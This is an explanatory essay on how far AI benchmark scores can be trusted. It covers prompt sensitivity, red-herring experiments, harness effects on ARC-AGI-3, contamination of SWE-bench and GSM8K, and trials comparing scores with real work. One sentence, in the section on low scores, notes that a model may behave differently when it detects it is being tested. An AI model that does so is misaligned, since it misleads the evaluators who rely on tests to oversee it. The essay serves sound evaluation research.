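| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 150 | 158 |

The small model in the last row looks stable from its totals alone, but 30% of its answers changed between right and wrong. Shuffling probably wasn't the main cause. When Ku asked this model each question five times, it gave the same answer every time on only 35% of them. A tester who shuffled the options once and saw an answer change could easily mistake chance variation for an effect of the order.

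Wording made little difference either. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% whether the prompt was minimal, described an expert tutor and a method, or required a single-letter answer. In a smaller check, *ReasonIF* (2025) found no significant difference between two prompts in how well three reasoning models followed instructions about their reasoning. The law test, however, was so easy for the strongest models that they scored close to 100%. If order and wording matter mainly when a model is unsure, few of its questions could show the effect. Order and wording might affect the same models more on a benchmark where they score 60%.

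Repeating a question can also show whether a mistake is a slip. On the larger set of questions, GPT-5's first answer was wrong on 28, and taking the most common of five answers corrected 18 of them. For Claude Opus 4, the same method corrected 13 of 30 wrong answers but changed four right answers to wrong ones. Asking again would therefore catch many of these mistakes, which casts doubt on Ku's conclusion that the leading models' mistakes are mostly the same every time. Most of the mistakes on BrainBench's trick questions did recur, however.

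Researchers can make a similar check on people. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes giving participants a second try at reasoning questions they had got wrong, to see whether their errors were consistent. But people may remember their first attempt, whereas a model in a new conversation does not, which makes it easy to repeat a test on a model. Relying on a single test is risky because a model that solves a problem 70% of the time will pass most single demonstrations, and a buyer who sees one may think the model is reliable.

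### Changed numbers and irrelevant details

Other experiments rewrite the problem but keep the method of solving it. Suppose Sara picks 12 apples on Monday and twice as many on Tuesday, and a pupil has to find the total. A researcher can rename Sara, change the 12 to 17, or add that three of Tuesday's apples were small. None of these changes affects how the pupil has to solve the problem, although 17 is a little harder to double than 12.

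*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) tested models on altered grade-school mathematics problems. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, reports that adding one irrelevant clause lowered scores by up to 65% in that study, and that one irrelevant sentence lowered them sharply in an earlier study by Freda Shi and colleagues. This may be because school problems rarely contain unneeded numbers, so a model trained on many of them may learn to use every number it finds.

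Akimitsu tested whether newer models still have this weakness on much harder material. The test has 60 graduate microeconomics problems, on topics such as monopoly, labour supply and bargaining, each with one verified answer. A typical problem is 226 words long. A second version of each problem adds a passage of about 37 words that looks relevant but doesn't change the answer. Akimitsu posed both versions with and without a request for a complete explanation. 38 models answered each of the four variants five times, giving 45,402 usable answers. A separate model marked most of these against the answer key, and another model gave the same mark for 97.6% of a sample.

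The models answered 58.7% of questions correctly without the red herring. Adding it cut their accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, or about a fifth of the answers they would otherwise have got right. Accuracy fell for 37 of the 38 models, by as much as 27.3 points. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points but did not make the red herring less harmful. A reader who checked only whether the final answer followed from the stated reasoning would miss most of the harm, because it did so almost as often with the red herring (84.6%) as without it (85.9%).

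Average scores fell from 66.5% to 55.1% for models that reason by default, and from 44.3% to 30.4% for models with no reasoning mode. Akimitsu concludes that reasoning gives no protection. The losses in points are similar, but the reasoning models lost 17% of their correct answers and the others lost 31%. The two groups also contain different models, so a better test would switch reasoning on and off in the same model. Still, the 11-point loss shows that the problem also affects reasoning models, at least on questions this hard.

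Akimitsu also asked each model, in a separate conversation, to rate each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. The table divides the problems into rough quarters by these ratings. The average loss on the rated problems was 12.6 points.

| Model's rating | Without red herring | With red herring | Loss in points | Never solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest quarter | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 | 14.2% |
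| Second quarter | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 | 12.8% |
| Third quarter | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 | 20.4% |
| Hardest quarter | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 | 42.3% |

The red herring hurt performance most on the problems that models rated easy, which are the ones a user is least likely to check. Part of this pattern arises because a model that never solves a problem can't do worse on it, and such cases were three times as common in the hardest quarter as in the easiest (last column). When Akimitsu kept only the problems a model had solved at least half the time, the trend was half as steep and could have been due to chance. The evidence for the title's "more confident" is even weaker. Models rated the versions with red herrings 0.18 points easier on average, which could also be due to chance (p = .07).

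No people took the exam, and Akimitsu keeps the problems private so that they stay out of training data. Readers therefore can't judge whether the passages would also have misled a good economist. The experiment also didn't test harmless passages of the same length, so some of the drop in scores may come from longer text rather than misleading text.

The models still solved 46% of the problems with a red herring, so it would be wrong to conclude that they know no economics. The opposite mistake, overestimating the models, is probably more common. Exam questions usually contain only what the candidate needs, while a real legal file or company report is full of irrelevant material, so a score on problems without red herrings may overstate how well a model will handle such documents.

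### People are sensitive too

Irrelevant details also mislead people. Around 1980, French researchers told primary-school pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Many pupils added the two numbers. Adults respond to wording even when the facts are the same. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. 72% of participants chose the programme with a certain outcome when the description said that 200 people would be saved, but only 22% chose it when the description said that 400 would die.

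It would therefore be unfair to say that a model cannot reason just because a red herring misled it. Without human results on the same problems, it is hard to tell whether models are more easily misled than people. Graduate students might lose more or fewer than 12 points on Akimitsu's exam.

The difference between people and models is much clearer when a change leaves the meaning untouched. Among some open models, labelling the answer options with numbers instead of letters changed which model came first. No examiner would expect that to change the ranking of a class. People's errors also vary more from one person to the next. A confusing sentence in an exam paper misleads only some candidates, but if it reliably misleads a model, it will mislead every copy of that model, so asking a second copy is less of a check than asking a second person.

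### Two ARC-AGI-3 scores on the same day

The software that runs a model during a test, called the harness, can matter as much as the question. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on the same puzzle games. Each game takes many moves, and the two scores came from harnesses that carry over different information between moves. The standard harness lets the model keep the notes it chooses to write. The other, called the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

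The two published scores also come from different reasoning settings, maximum effort for the 62.7% and high effort for the 99.9%. ARC Prize tested both harnesses at every setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

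At the same effort, the adapter added between 36 and 81 points. With the adapter, the reasoning setting made almost no difference, perhaps because a model that keeps its earlier conclusions doesn't have to work them out again at every move. Human players remember the last move automatically, so someone used to testing people would have no reason to look for a memory setting.

News reports soon mixed scores from the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. Readers had good reason to be surprised only by this smaller rise, which is still remarkable.

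ARC Prize compares models using the standard harness because it gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, which ARC Prize believes a future general AI should be able to manage with. OpenAI prefers settings that match its own products. The standard harness puts models trained to rely on stored reasoning at a disadvantage, while a score from a developer's own harness partly measures the developer's software. For a company choosing a model, the most useful score is the one from the harness closest to what it will use. The 99.9% score is a poor guide for a company whose own software discards the model's reasoning after every step.

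### What an error bar leaves out

Some benchmark scores come with an error bar, which usually reflects only the limited number of questions. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a model that scores 80% on 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.3 points, and the 95% interval is 80% plus or minus 2.5 points. That interval estimates how the model would do on other questions of the same kind, with the same prompt and harness.

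Suppose that the model's score also varies between reasonable set-ups, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the two sources of variation are independent, the total standard error is

√(1.3² + 3²) ≈ 3.3

The interval is now plus or minus 6.4 points. Using 10,000 questions would reduce this only to 5.9, because adding questions doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of set-up. Running the original 1,000 questions in four randomly chosen set-ups and averaging the results would reduce it to about 3.8.

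Testing two models with the same prompt doesn't solve the problem unless the prompt helps or hurts both equally. Sclar and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the formats that suited one model and those that suited another. A four-point lead can therefore be well outside the usual error bars and still disappear with another prompt. *Lifting the benchmark iceberg with item-response theory* (Schilling-Wilhelmi, Alampara and Jablonka, 2025) likewise attributes much of the variation in model rankings to hidden implementation choices.

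Gemma 4 31B is an extreme case. It scored 88% on 3,679 questions in one of Parupudi's set-ups, where the usual error bar would be about one point either way, but 31% in another. The width of an interval that includes variation between set-ups depends on which set-ups count as reasonable, which is not a statistical question. Someone who thinks chat models shouldn't be scored by the probability they give each option would exclude the set-ups that do this, and get a narrower interval.

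### Why a low score proves less about a model

When a person fails a fair exam, it is most likely because they could not answer the questions. They understood the instructions, had a working memory and usually wanted to pass. People testing a model have to make sure it had the equivalent of these advantages.

After GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's engineers read records of its attempts. They found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). When the harness kept the reasoning and summarized earlier moves, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The company has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra also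 showed a large effect from the same kind of change.

A limit on response length can also lower a model's score. In a trial run of the economics exam, Akimitsu limited each response to 8,000 tokens, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the limit before finishing its answer in three of six attempts. Marking these responses wrong would have made the model seem to know less economics than it did. Akimitsu raised the limit to 32,000 tokens and excluded any response that was still cut off. Turning off the reasoning phase has a smaller effect but can still make a score misleading. On Ku's law questions, it raised GPT-5's error rate from 1.2% to 4.5%.

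A success is therefore more informative than a failure. If a model solves a problem whose answer it could hardly have guessed or copied, it can solve that problem in at least one set-up. A failure shows only that it didn't solve the problem in the set-up tested. A low score becomes better evidence of inability when testers have read the failed attempts, removed limits that cut answers short, tried several prompts and harnesses, and found that further effort no longer raises the score. Even then, a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

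With enough help, a model's score no longer reflects its own ability alone. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness where it could write and run code, and treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. That distinction matters when comparing the model with people who had no such tools. It matters much less when assessing whether a model could help someone break into a computer system, since an attacker can use any tools available. Developers who report a low score on such a test should also report how hard they tried to raise it, because an attacker may try harder.

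## Detecting test questions that a model has already seen

When rewording a question lowers a model's score, one possible reason is that the original was in the model's training data. Researchers use "contamination" to mean the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in training data. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare it to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by working through every question and the other with prior access to the answer key. Someone who sees only the scores can't distinguish the two students.

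### Leaked questions in human exams and in training data

A candidate with leaked exam questions can memorise only a limited number of them, and she usually knows that she has seen them before. Exam boards can also compare her with candidates who haven't seen the questions. *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing* (2020) describes a way to monitor reused questions and detect when answers to one of them stop fitting the earlier pattern. *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data and Application to Cheating Detection* (2019) presents a statistical model for finding both leaked questions and the candidates who had seen them, using response times as well as answers where the exam recorded both.

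Developers train language models on much of the public web, so a benchmark can get into the training data by accident. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes how software that collects web pages may copy the benchmark's own files, as well as blog posts, teaching materials and written solutions that discuss the same problems in other words. People also copy new benchmarks across repositories and forums soon after release, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), so developers struggle to keep them out of later training data. A model can be trained on thousands of benchmark items this way, and its developer may not know which ones.

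Even when a test is kept secret, a model may have seen the answers in its training data. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private medical benchmark that its makers wrote from published case reports. The questions never leaked, but the reports are on the web, so a model may already associate each patient's symptoms with the right diagnosis. A model with web access can also find answers during the test, even if its training data contained none of them.

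### How much memorised items raise a score

Suppose a model scores 80% on a benchmark, and it has memorised 30% of the items and always gets those right. If x is its accuracy on the remaining items, then

0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × x = 0.80

so x is 0.50 / 0.70, or about 71%. That is the score to expect on new items of the same kind. For any memorised share m, the formula is

score on new items = (published score − m) / (1 − m)

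Memorising 30% of the items raised the score by only 9 points, because the model would have solved most of them anyway. Memorising the same share would raise a true score of 93% to 95%, but a true score of 29% to 50%. Contamination can therefore make a weak model look much closer to a strong one than it is.

Like the 2020 study of leaked exam questions, the calculation assumes that anyone who has seen an item answers it correctly and that having seen it is unrelated to ability. It also assumes that the memorised items are no easier or harder than the rest. The model's true score is still 80% if it would have solved all the memorised items anyway, but 50% if it would have failed them all. So even a developer who knew which items were in the training data would not know how much those items had changed the score.

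### Text overlap and canary strings

The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data for runs of words that also appear in the test, as the developers of GPT-3 did in 2020. Outsiders can't do this for most leading models because they don't have access to the training data. The search also misses test items that have been reworded. One problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, says that James writes a 3-page letter to 2 different friends twice a week, and asks how many pages he writes in a year. A reworded version on a web page might describe a woman who sends three pages to each of her two sisters every Monday and Thursday. The search would miss that page because the two texts share no long run of words, even though the answer to both is 624.

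Such near-copies are common. Spiesberger (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo, a model whose developers publish that data, for items with the same content as test items but different wording. The data contained equivalents of 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, and of all the problems in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Standard filters miss these equivalents. Angulo and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment in which training a fairly small model on rephrased test items raised its score to GPT-4's level.

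Some benchmark authors put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in every file they release so that developers can delete any document containing it before training. If a model can later reproduce the string, at least one such document was in its training data. But filtering only works if developers choose to do it, and it misses documents without the string, such as a forum post that discusses a question. A model that reproduces the string also may not have learned any of the answers.

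### Asking a model for the part it wasn't shown

Researchers who can't see a model's training data can check whether the model has already seen a test question by showing it part of the question and asking for something it could not work out from that part. They have done this most thoroughly with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 public Python projects. In each task, the model gets the project's code and a real report of a bug or missing feature, called an issue, and hidden tests check its fix. The programmers' original fix is public, so a model may have learned it in training.

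Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models only the name of the project and the text of the issue, without the code or a list of files, and asked which file needed changing. The best model, OpenAI's o3, named a correct file for 76% of the tasks. The table shows o3's results after the researchers removed issues that mentioned a file path or an import statement.

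| Source of the issues | o3 named a correct file |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 63% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 50% |
| Other popular Python projects | 47% |

A programmer who knows a project well can often guess the file from the issue, and the 47% on other projects suggests that o3 can too. Liang and colleagues attribute the higher scores on SWE-bench to memory of particular tasks and excessive familiarity with the 12 projects. Other causes may have contributed. Reviewers left vague issues out of SWE-bench Verified, which makes the right file easier to guess, and newer issues may involve files that didn't exist when o3 was trained.

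The result of another of their tests is harder to explain without memorisation. The researchers deleted the functions that the original fix had changed and asked models to write them again without a description of what each function should do. For tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 35% of the five-token sequences in Claude 4 Opus's answers matched the original fix, compared with 18% for newer issues from the same projects. In a separate test, the researchers showed models the lines just before a fix and asked them to continue. The models reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 12% to 32% of tasks. However, a short passage could match by luck, and the researchers did not run this test on newer issues.

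Although recitation can show that a model has seen a test item, the model may also have seen items it fails to recite. It may have learned the idea of the solution without the exact text, or a different prompt might have led it to produce the text. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that later training can hide contamination from detection methods.

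### Memorised fixes and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons.

To test for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out anything they had memorized. Each of the three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5 had the answers and could have given them away, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for hints. The examples prove that each model had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not publish how many each had seen or how much this raised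 its score.

The other reason is faulty marking. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious faults in the tests or description of about 82 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one task's tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks. The known faulty tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark.

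Memorisation raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so the two faults can partly cancel out. They also interact, because a model that has memorised the original fix can supply the name that the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new parameter that was not specified in the description, and in its written reasoning the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

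Suppose 16% of a benchmark's tasks have faulty tests that only the original fix can pass. A model that can write a correct fix for 90% of all tasks, but has memorised none of the original fixes, scores about 76%. A weaker model that can write a correct fix for only 80%, but has memorised the original fix for half of the tasks with faulty tests, scores about 75%. Someone comparing the two scores would think the models are about equally good.

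OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful gains in real software development. The audit gives good reason to distrust small differences near the top, where the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, but it doesn't show that most of an 80% score comes from memory. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found fewer and milder cases of contamination using the same method. But OpenAI has since had to audit that benchmark for flaws as well, after the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

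### Comparing items from before and after the training cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date when its training data ends. If a model does much better on items published before this date than on later ones, it may have memorised the earlier items. But the later items may be harder, or cover subjects that appear less in its training data. Liang and colleagues' comparison with newer issues has this weakness.

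Comparing models from before and after a benchmark's release is no easier. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried this with 12 models and 11 benchmarks, but for nine of the benchmarks no model was old enough for them to be sure it hadn't seen the questions. When they used 69 older models, the few unexposed ones were so much weaker than the others that the sign of the estimated effect of exposure on GSM8K depended on how they weighted the items. Exam boards rarely have this difficulty, because candidates who haven't seen a leaked question can be just as able as those who have.

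*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by disguising each software project. A program reworded the issue, renamed the project's files and functions (the name QuerySet might become LedgerSuite, for example), reordered the code and rewrote the part near the bug, while checking that the software behaved as before. The disguise lowered the success rates of four models, including GPT-5.1, by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified. It did not lower their success rates on tasks created after the models' release, although the models needed more steps. If the disguise had simply made tasks harder, it should have lowered success rates on the new tasks too.

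Memorised answers may not explain the whole drop. Renaming everything in a well-known project also keeps a model from using general knowledge of how that project works, which a human programmer would use too. If the newer tasks came from less familiar projects, the models had less of this knowledge to lose.

### Writing fresh items of matched difficulty

The cleanest comparison uses new items that are as hard as the old ones. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes such a set for GSM8K, which had been public since 2021. People wrote the new problems without help from any language model. Other people solved each one independently, and the researchers discarded any problem on which the answers disagreed. They matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to GSM8K's. The resulting set, GSM1k,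 has 1,205 problems, which they kept private.

The researchers also checked that the two sets were equally difficult. Given four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two models whose training data dated from before GSM8K's release did about equally well on both sets.

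Several models did worse on the new problems, by up to 8 percentage points. The Phi and Mistral families dropped across nearly all sizes and versions, while the GPT, Claude and Gemini models hardly dropped. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to drop more, with a correlation of about .6, which suggests memorisation explains part of the gap. Even the models that dropped could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still got more than half of GSM1k right. If memorised answers caused the entire loss, Phi-2 had memorised only about one in eight GSM8K problems.

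The leading models may still have seen GSM8K. A model that solves 95% of new problems would score only 1.5 points higher on the old ones if it had memorised 30% of them, and with 1,205 problems, a gap that small is hard to tell from chance. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the view that the strongest models may have seen the test but had learned to do the arithmetic anyway. In the Mistral family, only the largest model showed no drop, and it seems unlikely that the company had removed the test problems from the training data for that model alone.

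New test questions are expensive and don't stay unseen. Testing other companies' models on GSM1k required sending its problems to those companies' servers, and some problems were held back in case of a leak.

### Training models on the test on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of contamination directly by adding test questions to a model's training data themselves. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, 2026) trained small models from scratch on data that contained between zero and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. With up to 10 copies, scores stayed close to those of clean models. With around 100, they jumped to almost perfect. The gains vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised text without learning any mathematics.

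For the largest of these models, 100 copies made up about 2% of all the training data, which is a very high dose. A leading model trains on far more text, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that adding fresh data weakened the effect. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so we can't simply assume that a few copies would be as harmful, or as harmless, in a model thousands of times larger.

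In *LeakScale*, by contrast, Singh (2026) found gains that survived rewording. Each of the 2,048 tasks offered four possible values for a short program or database query, and only a private list paired the task's code with the right value, so a model could not work out the answer however capable it was. Singh trained two copies of each model on the answers to different halves of the tasks, then compared the copies on each task. Models scored 25%, as expected from guessing, on tasks whose answers were not in their training, and between 28% and 36% on tasks whose answers were. When the tasks were reworded, training on the answers still raised scores by 3 to 10 points.

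The results conflict less than they seem to. Singh's reworded tasks still contained the code that the model had learned to connect with an answer, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues' models depended on reciting a long solution word for word. Rewording a question therefore exposes memory of its wording but may not reveal that a model has memorized the answer. Singh's results also show that models can fail questions they have already seen. His models had trained on each answer 64 times, yet the best of them scored only as well as if it had remembered one answer in seven and guessed the rest. The exact figure means little, because he ran the added training at reduced strength.

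Contamination may matter less for rankings than for scores. Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models on 3,691 items from four benchmarks, in both original and reworded form. The two rankings had a correlation of .997, and no model moved more than three places. Rewording could detect heavy contamination, since another model, trained heavily on GSM8K's test items, fell 17 places when the wording changed. But it missed all eight models trained on reworded items, and only newly written items revealed their contamination.

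These were mostly models from 2023 and 2024, and they ranged from weak to strong, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. The correlation doesn't show which of two leading models is better when their scores are a point apart. The comparison also can't show how much contamination has raised every model's score, since a drop shared by all of them might mean only that the reworded items are harder. On one benchmark, even uncontaminated models lost about 21 points.

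### Problems that nobody had solved

Contamination cannot explain a model's success on a problem that had no known answer. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* contains 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied and that were still open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, picked them from 652 open ones as especially interesting and difficult. A model has to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so a persuasive but wrong argument scores nothing.

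Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results. Five models each made one attempt per problem, without internet access and with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and different setups, Astra solved three more. By Bloom's standard, a human solution to any of the 68 problems would merit a paper in a leading journal.

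Astra cannot have recalled these solutions from its training data, because nobody had published any. It may well have recalled methods and earlier partial results, as mathematicians do. Solving five problems in one field doesn't show that its scores elsewhere are free of contamination, but it refutes the claim that Astra can only repeat what it has read. That claim is therefore not a good reason to dismiss worries about what such models can do.

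The 3% score, on the other hand, may understate how well models can find proofs, because translating a proof into Lean can take far more work than finding it. For an earlier Erdős problem that an OpenAI model resolved, the proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines. A model that failed within the budget may have been closer to a solution than its score of zero suggests.

The set will not stay uncontaminated for long. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the problems by 29 October 2026. However, no model tested by then had a published training cutoff later than June. Epoch AI can compare later models on the problems that were still unsolved at their cutoffs. Those will tend to be the hardest, so a later model's lower percentage would not mean that it was worse at mathematics.

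### Where recall ends and learning begins

A medical student who remembers the right dose of a drug hasn't cheated, even if she read it in the textbook that the examiner used to write the question. Angulo and colleagues argue that having seen information before counts as contamination only when it lets a system get its score without using the ability that the test is meant to measure. On this view, the same memorised fact can be legitimate in a test of medical knowledge and contamination in a test of diagnostic reasoning.

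Practice is harder to classify. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) counts training on a random half of a benchmark as contamination of the other half, even though the model has seen none of the questions in the second half. Students do much the same when they work through past exam papers. Teachers encourage this, and usually expect it to improve students' grasp of the subject as well as their marks.

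Spiesberger tested whether this happens in models. Training on reworded versions of some of a benchmark's items raised accuracy on its other items by 10 to 11 percentage points at realistic rates of contamination, and by up to 22 in controlled experiments. Most of the gain did not carry over to similar benchmarks, a pattern Spiesberger calls shallow generalisation. The improvement on new questions isn't recall, but the models had learned to do that particular test more than the skill it is meant to measure. How far a gain spreads is therefore more informative than whether a question was in the training data.

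Which learning is useful also depends on the job. A company that builds its website with Django, one of the 12 projects in SWE-bench, benefits from a model's familiarity with Django's code. The score on disguised projects is probably a better guide for a company whose code has never been public. The distinction between recall and reasoning matters much less when testing whether a model could help attack a computer system, because a memorised attack works just as well on any system that still has the same weakness.

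## Trials of whether test scores predict real work

A high score on questions that no model has seen can't come from memorised answers, but it doesn't show that the model can do a job. Psychologists have measured how well test scores predict people's job performance by comparing scores with ratings of their work in hundreds of studies. For AI models, most of the evidence comes from trials in which a model does real work, or people do their work with and without one. The results have often fallen short of what the models' test scores led people to expect.

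### What it would take to validate a score

Suppose a health service wants to know whether a medical benchmark predicts how well a model will advise patients. It would need benchmark scores for many models. It would also have to use each model in similar clinics and have someone who doesn't know the scores measure an outcome, such as the share of patients who go on to seek the right kind of care. If the models with higher scores gave better results, the service would still have to check that this held for new models and other clinics.

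There are few models to study. With 20 models and an observed correlation of .50, the 95% interval runs from .07 to .77, so the benchmark could be almost useless or could predict better than any common hiring method. If the 20 were variants of five base models, they might be little more informative than five models, for which the interval runs from −.68 to .96.

If the models came from different years, general progress would also raise the correlation, as it can between two benchmarks. The health service could avoid this by comparing only models released within a few months of each other, but it would then have even fewer models, with scores closer together.

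Models also go out of date quickly. During one eight-week laboratory trial in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model, and the trial's results came out six months after it ended. A study of law graduates can stay useful much longer, because next year's graduates will resemble this year's.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on benchmarks that imitate office work to correlate with real usefulness. This is reasonable, but they don't measure the correlation. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, offer some indirect support. They collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks, and found that AI has improved gradually across many tasks instead of jumping ahead on a few. If so, a model with a higher average score should usually be better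 at many kinds of text work. But the evaluations are workers' opinions of single tasks, and don't show how AI affected any business.

Most trials test one model or a handful, so they can show that a model with excellent scores gave disappointing results, but not how much a higher score would have helped. The results may have been disappointing because the test left out part of the job, because people used the model badly, or because their organisation failed to turn faster work into more output. The cause matters because training users won't help if the model lacks a skill the job needs, and a better model won't help a company much if its code reviewers are already overwhelmed.

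### GPT-4 and the bar exam

GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for lawyers in many American states, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023). The report put this at about the 90th percentile of candidates. GPT-3.5, the previous model, had scored 213, near the 10th percentile.

The legal scholar Eric Martínez then re-estimated the percentile. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) explains that the original comparison used February sittings of the exam in Illinois. Many February candidates have already failed in July, and they score well below candidates overall. Martínez compared the same score of 298 with those of other groups.

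| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile overall | On the essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | not given |
| July candidates | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

GPT-4 therefore looks like either an outstanding candidate or an average new lawyer with weak essays, depending on the group it is compared with. But even a correct percentile wouldn't show that GPT-4 could practise law. American candidates have usually spent three years at law school, and many have worked in a law office, so an examiner can assume, without testing it, that someone who passes also knows how to ask a client for a missing document or when to admit that a question is beyond them.

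*Caveat Lector* (2024) calls GPT-4's performance on the bar exam impressive, since parts of the exam require drafting memos about complicated legal situations, but argues that passing gives little insight into how the model would handle real legal problems. That would be true even if GPT-4 had beaten every candidate, because the exam works as the last check after a candidate's long training, and GPT-4 was trained very differently.

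### Fixes and papers that experts would reject

A fix that passes the hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified may still not be ready to use. In 2026 METR asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, to review fixes by AI agents (models that use tools to work through many steps by themselves). The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers also rejecting some of the original human fixes. A fix can pass the tests and still be badly written or break something the tests don't cover.

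A human programmer who submits a working fix has usually read the project's rules and will revise the code if a maintainer objects. METR points out that the agents had no chance to revise theirs. The result therefore shows that the benchmark overstates how much finished work the agents produced, but it doesn't show that they were incapable of finishing it.

Research is even harder to mark with a program. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the main question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given an unfamiliar kind of data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and access to rented processors.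 The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agent's paper.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired machines that kept crashing. But the authors clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents started with ideas much like the authors' own but dropped the most ambitious ones after experiments too small to be conclusive. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five hours. Neither agent used half of its budget for model use. The agents' AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the authors later criticised, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

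Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness, nearly all the same problems appeared, so the problems probably aren't specific to one model or harness.

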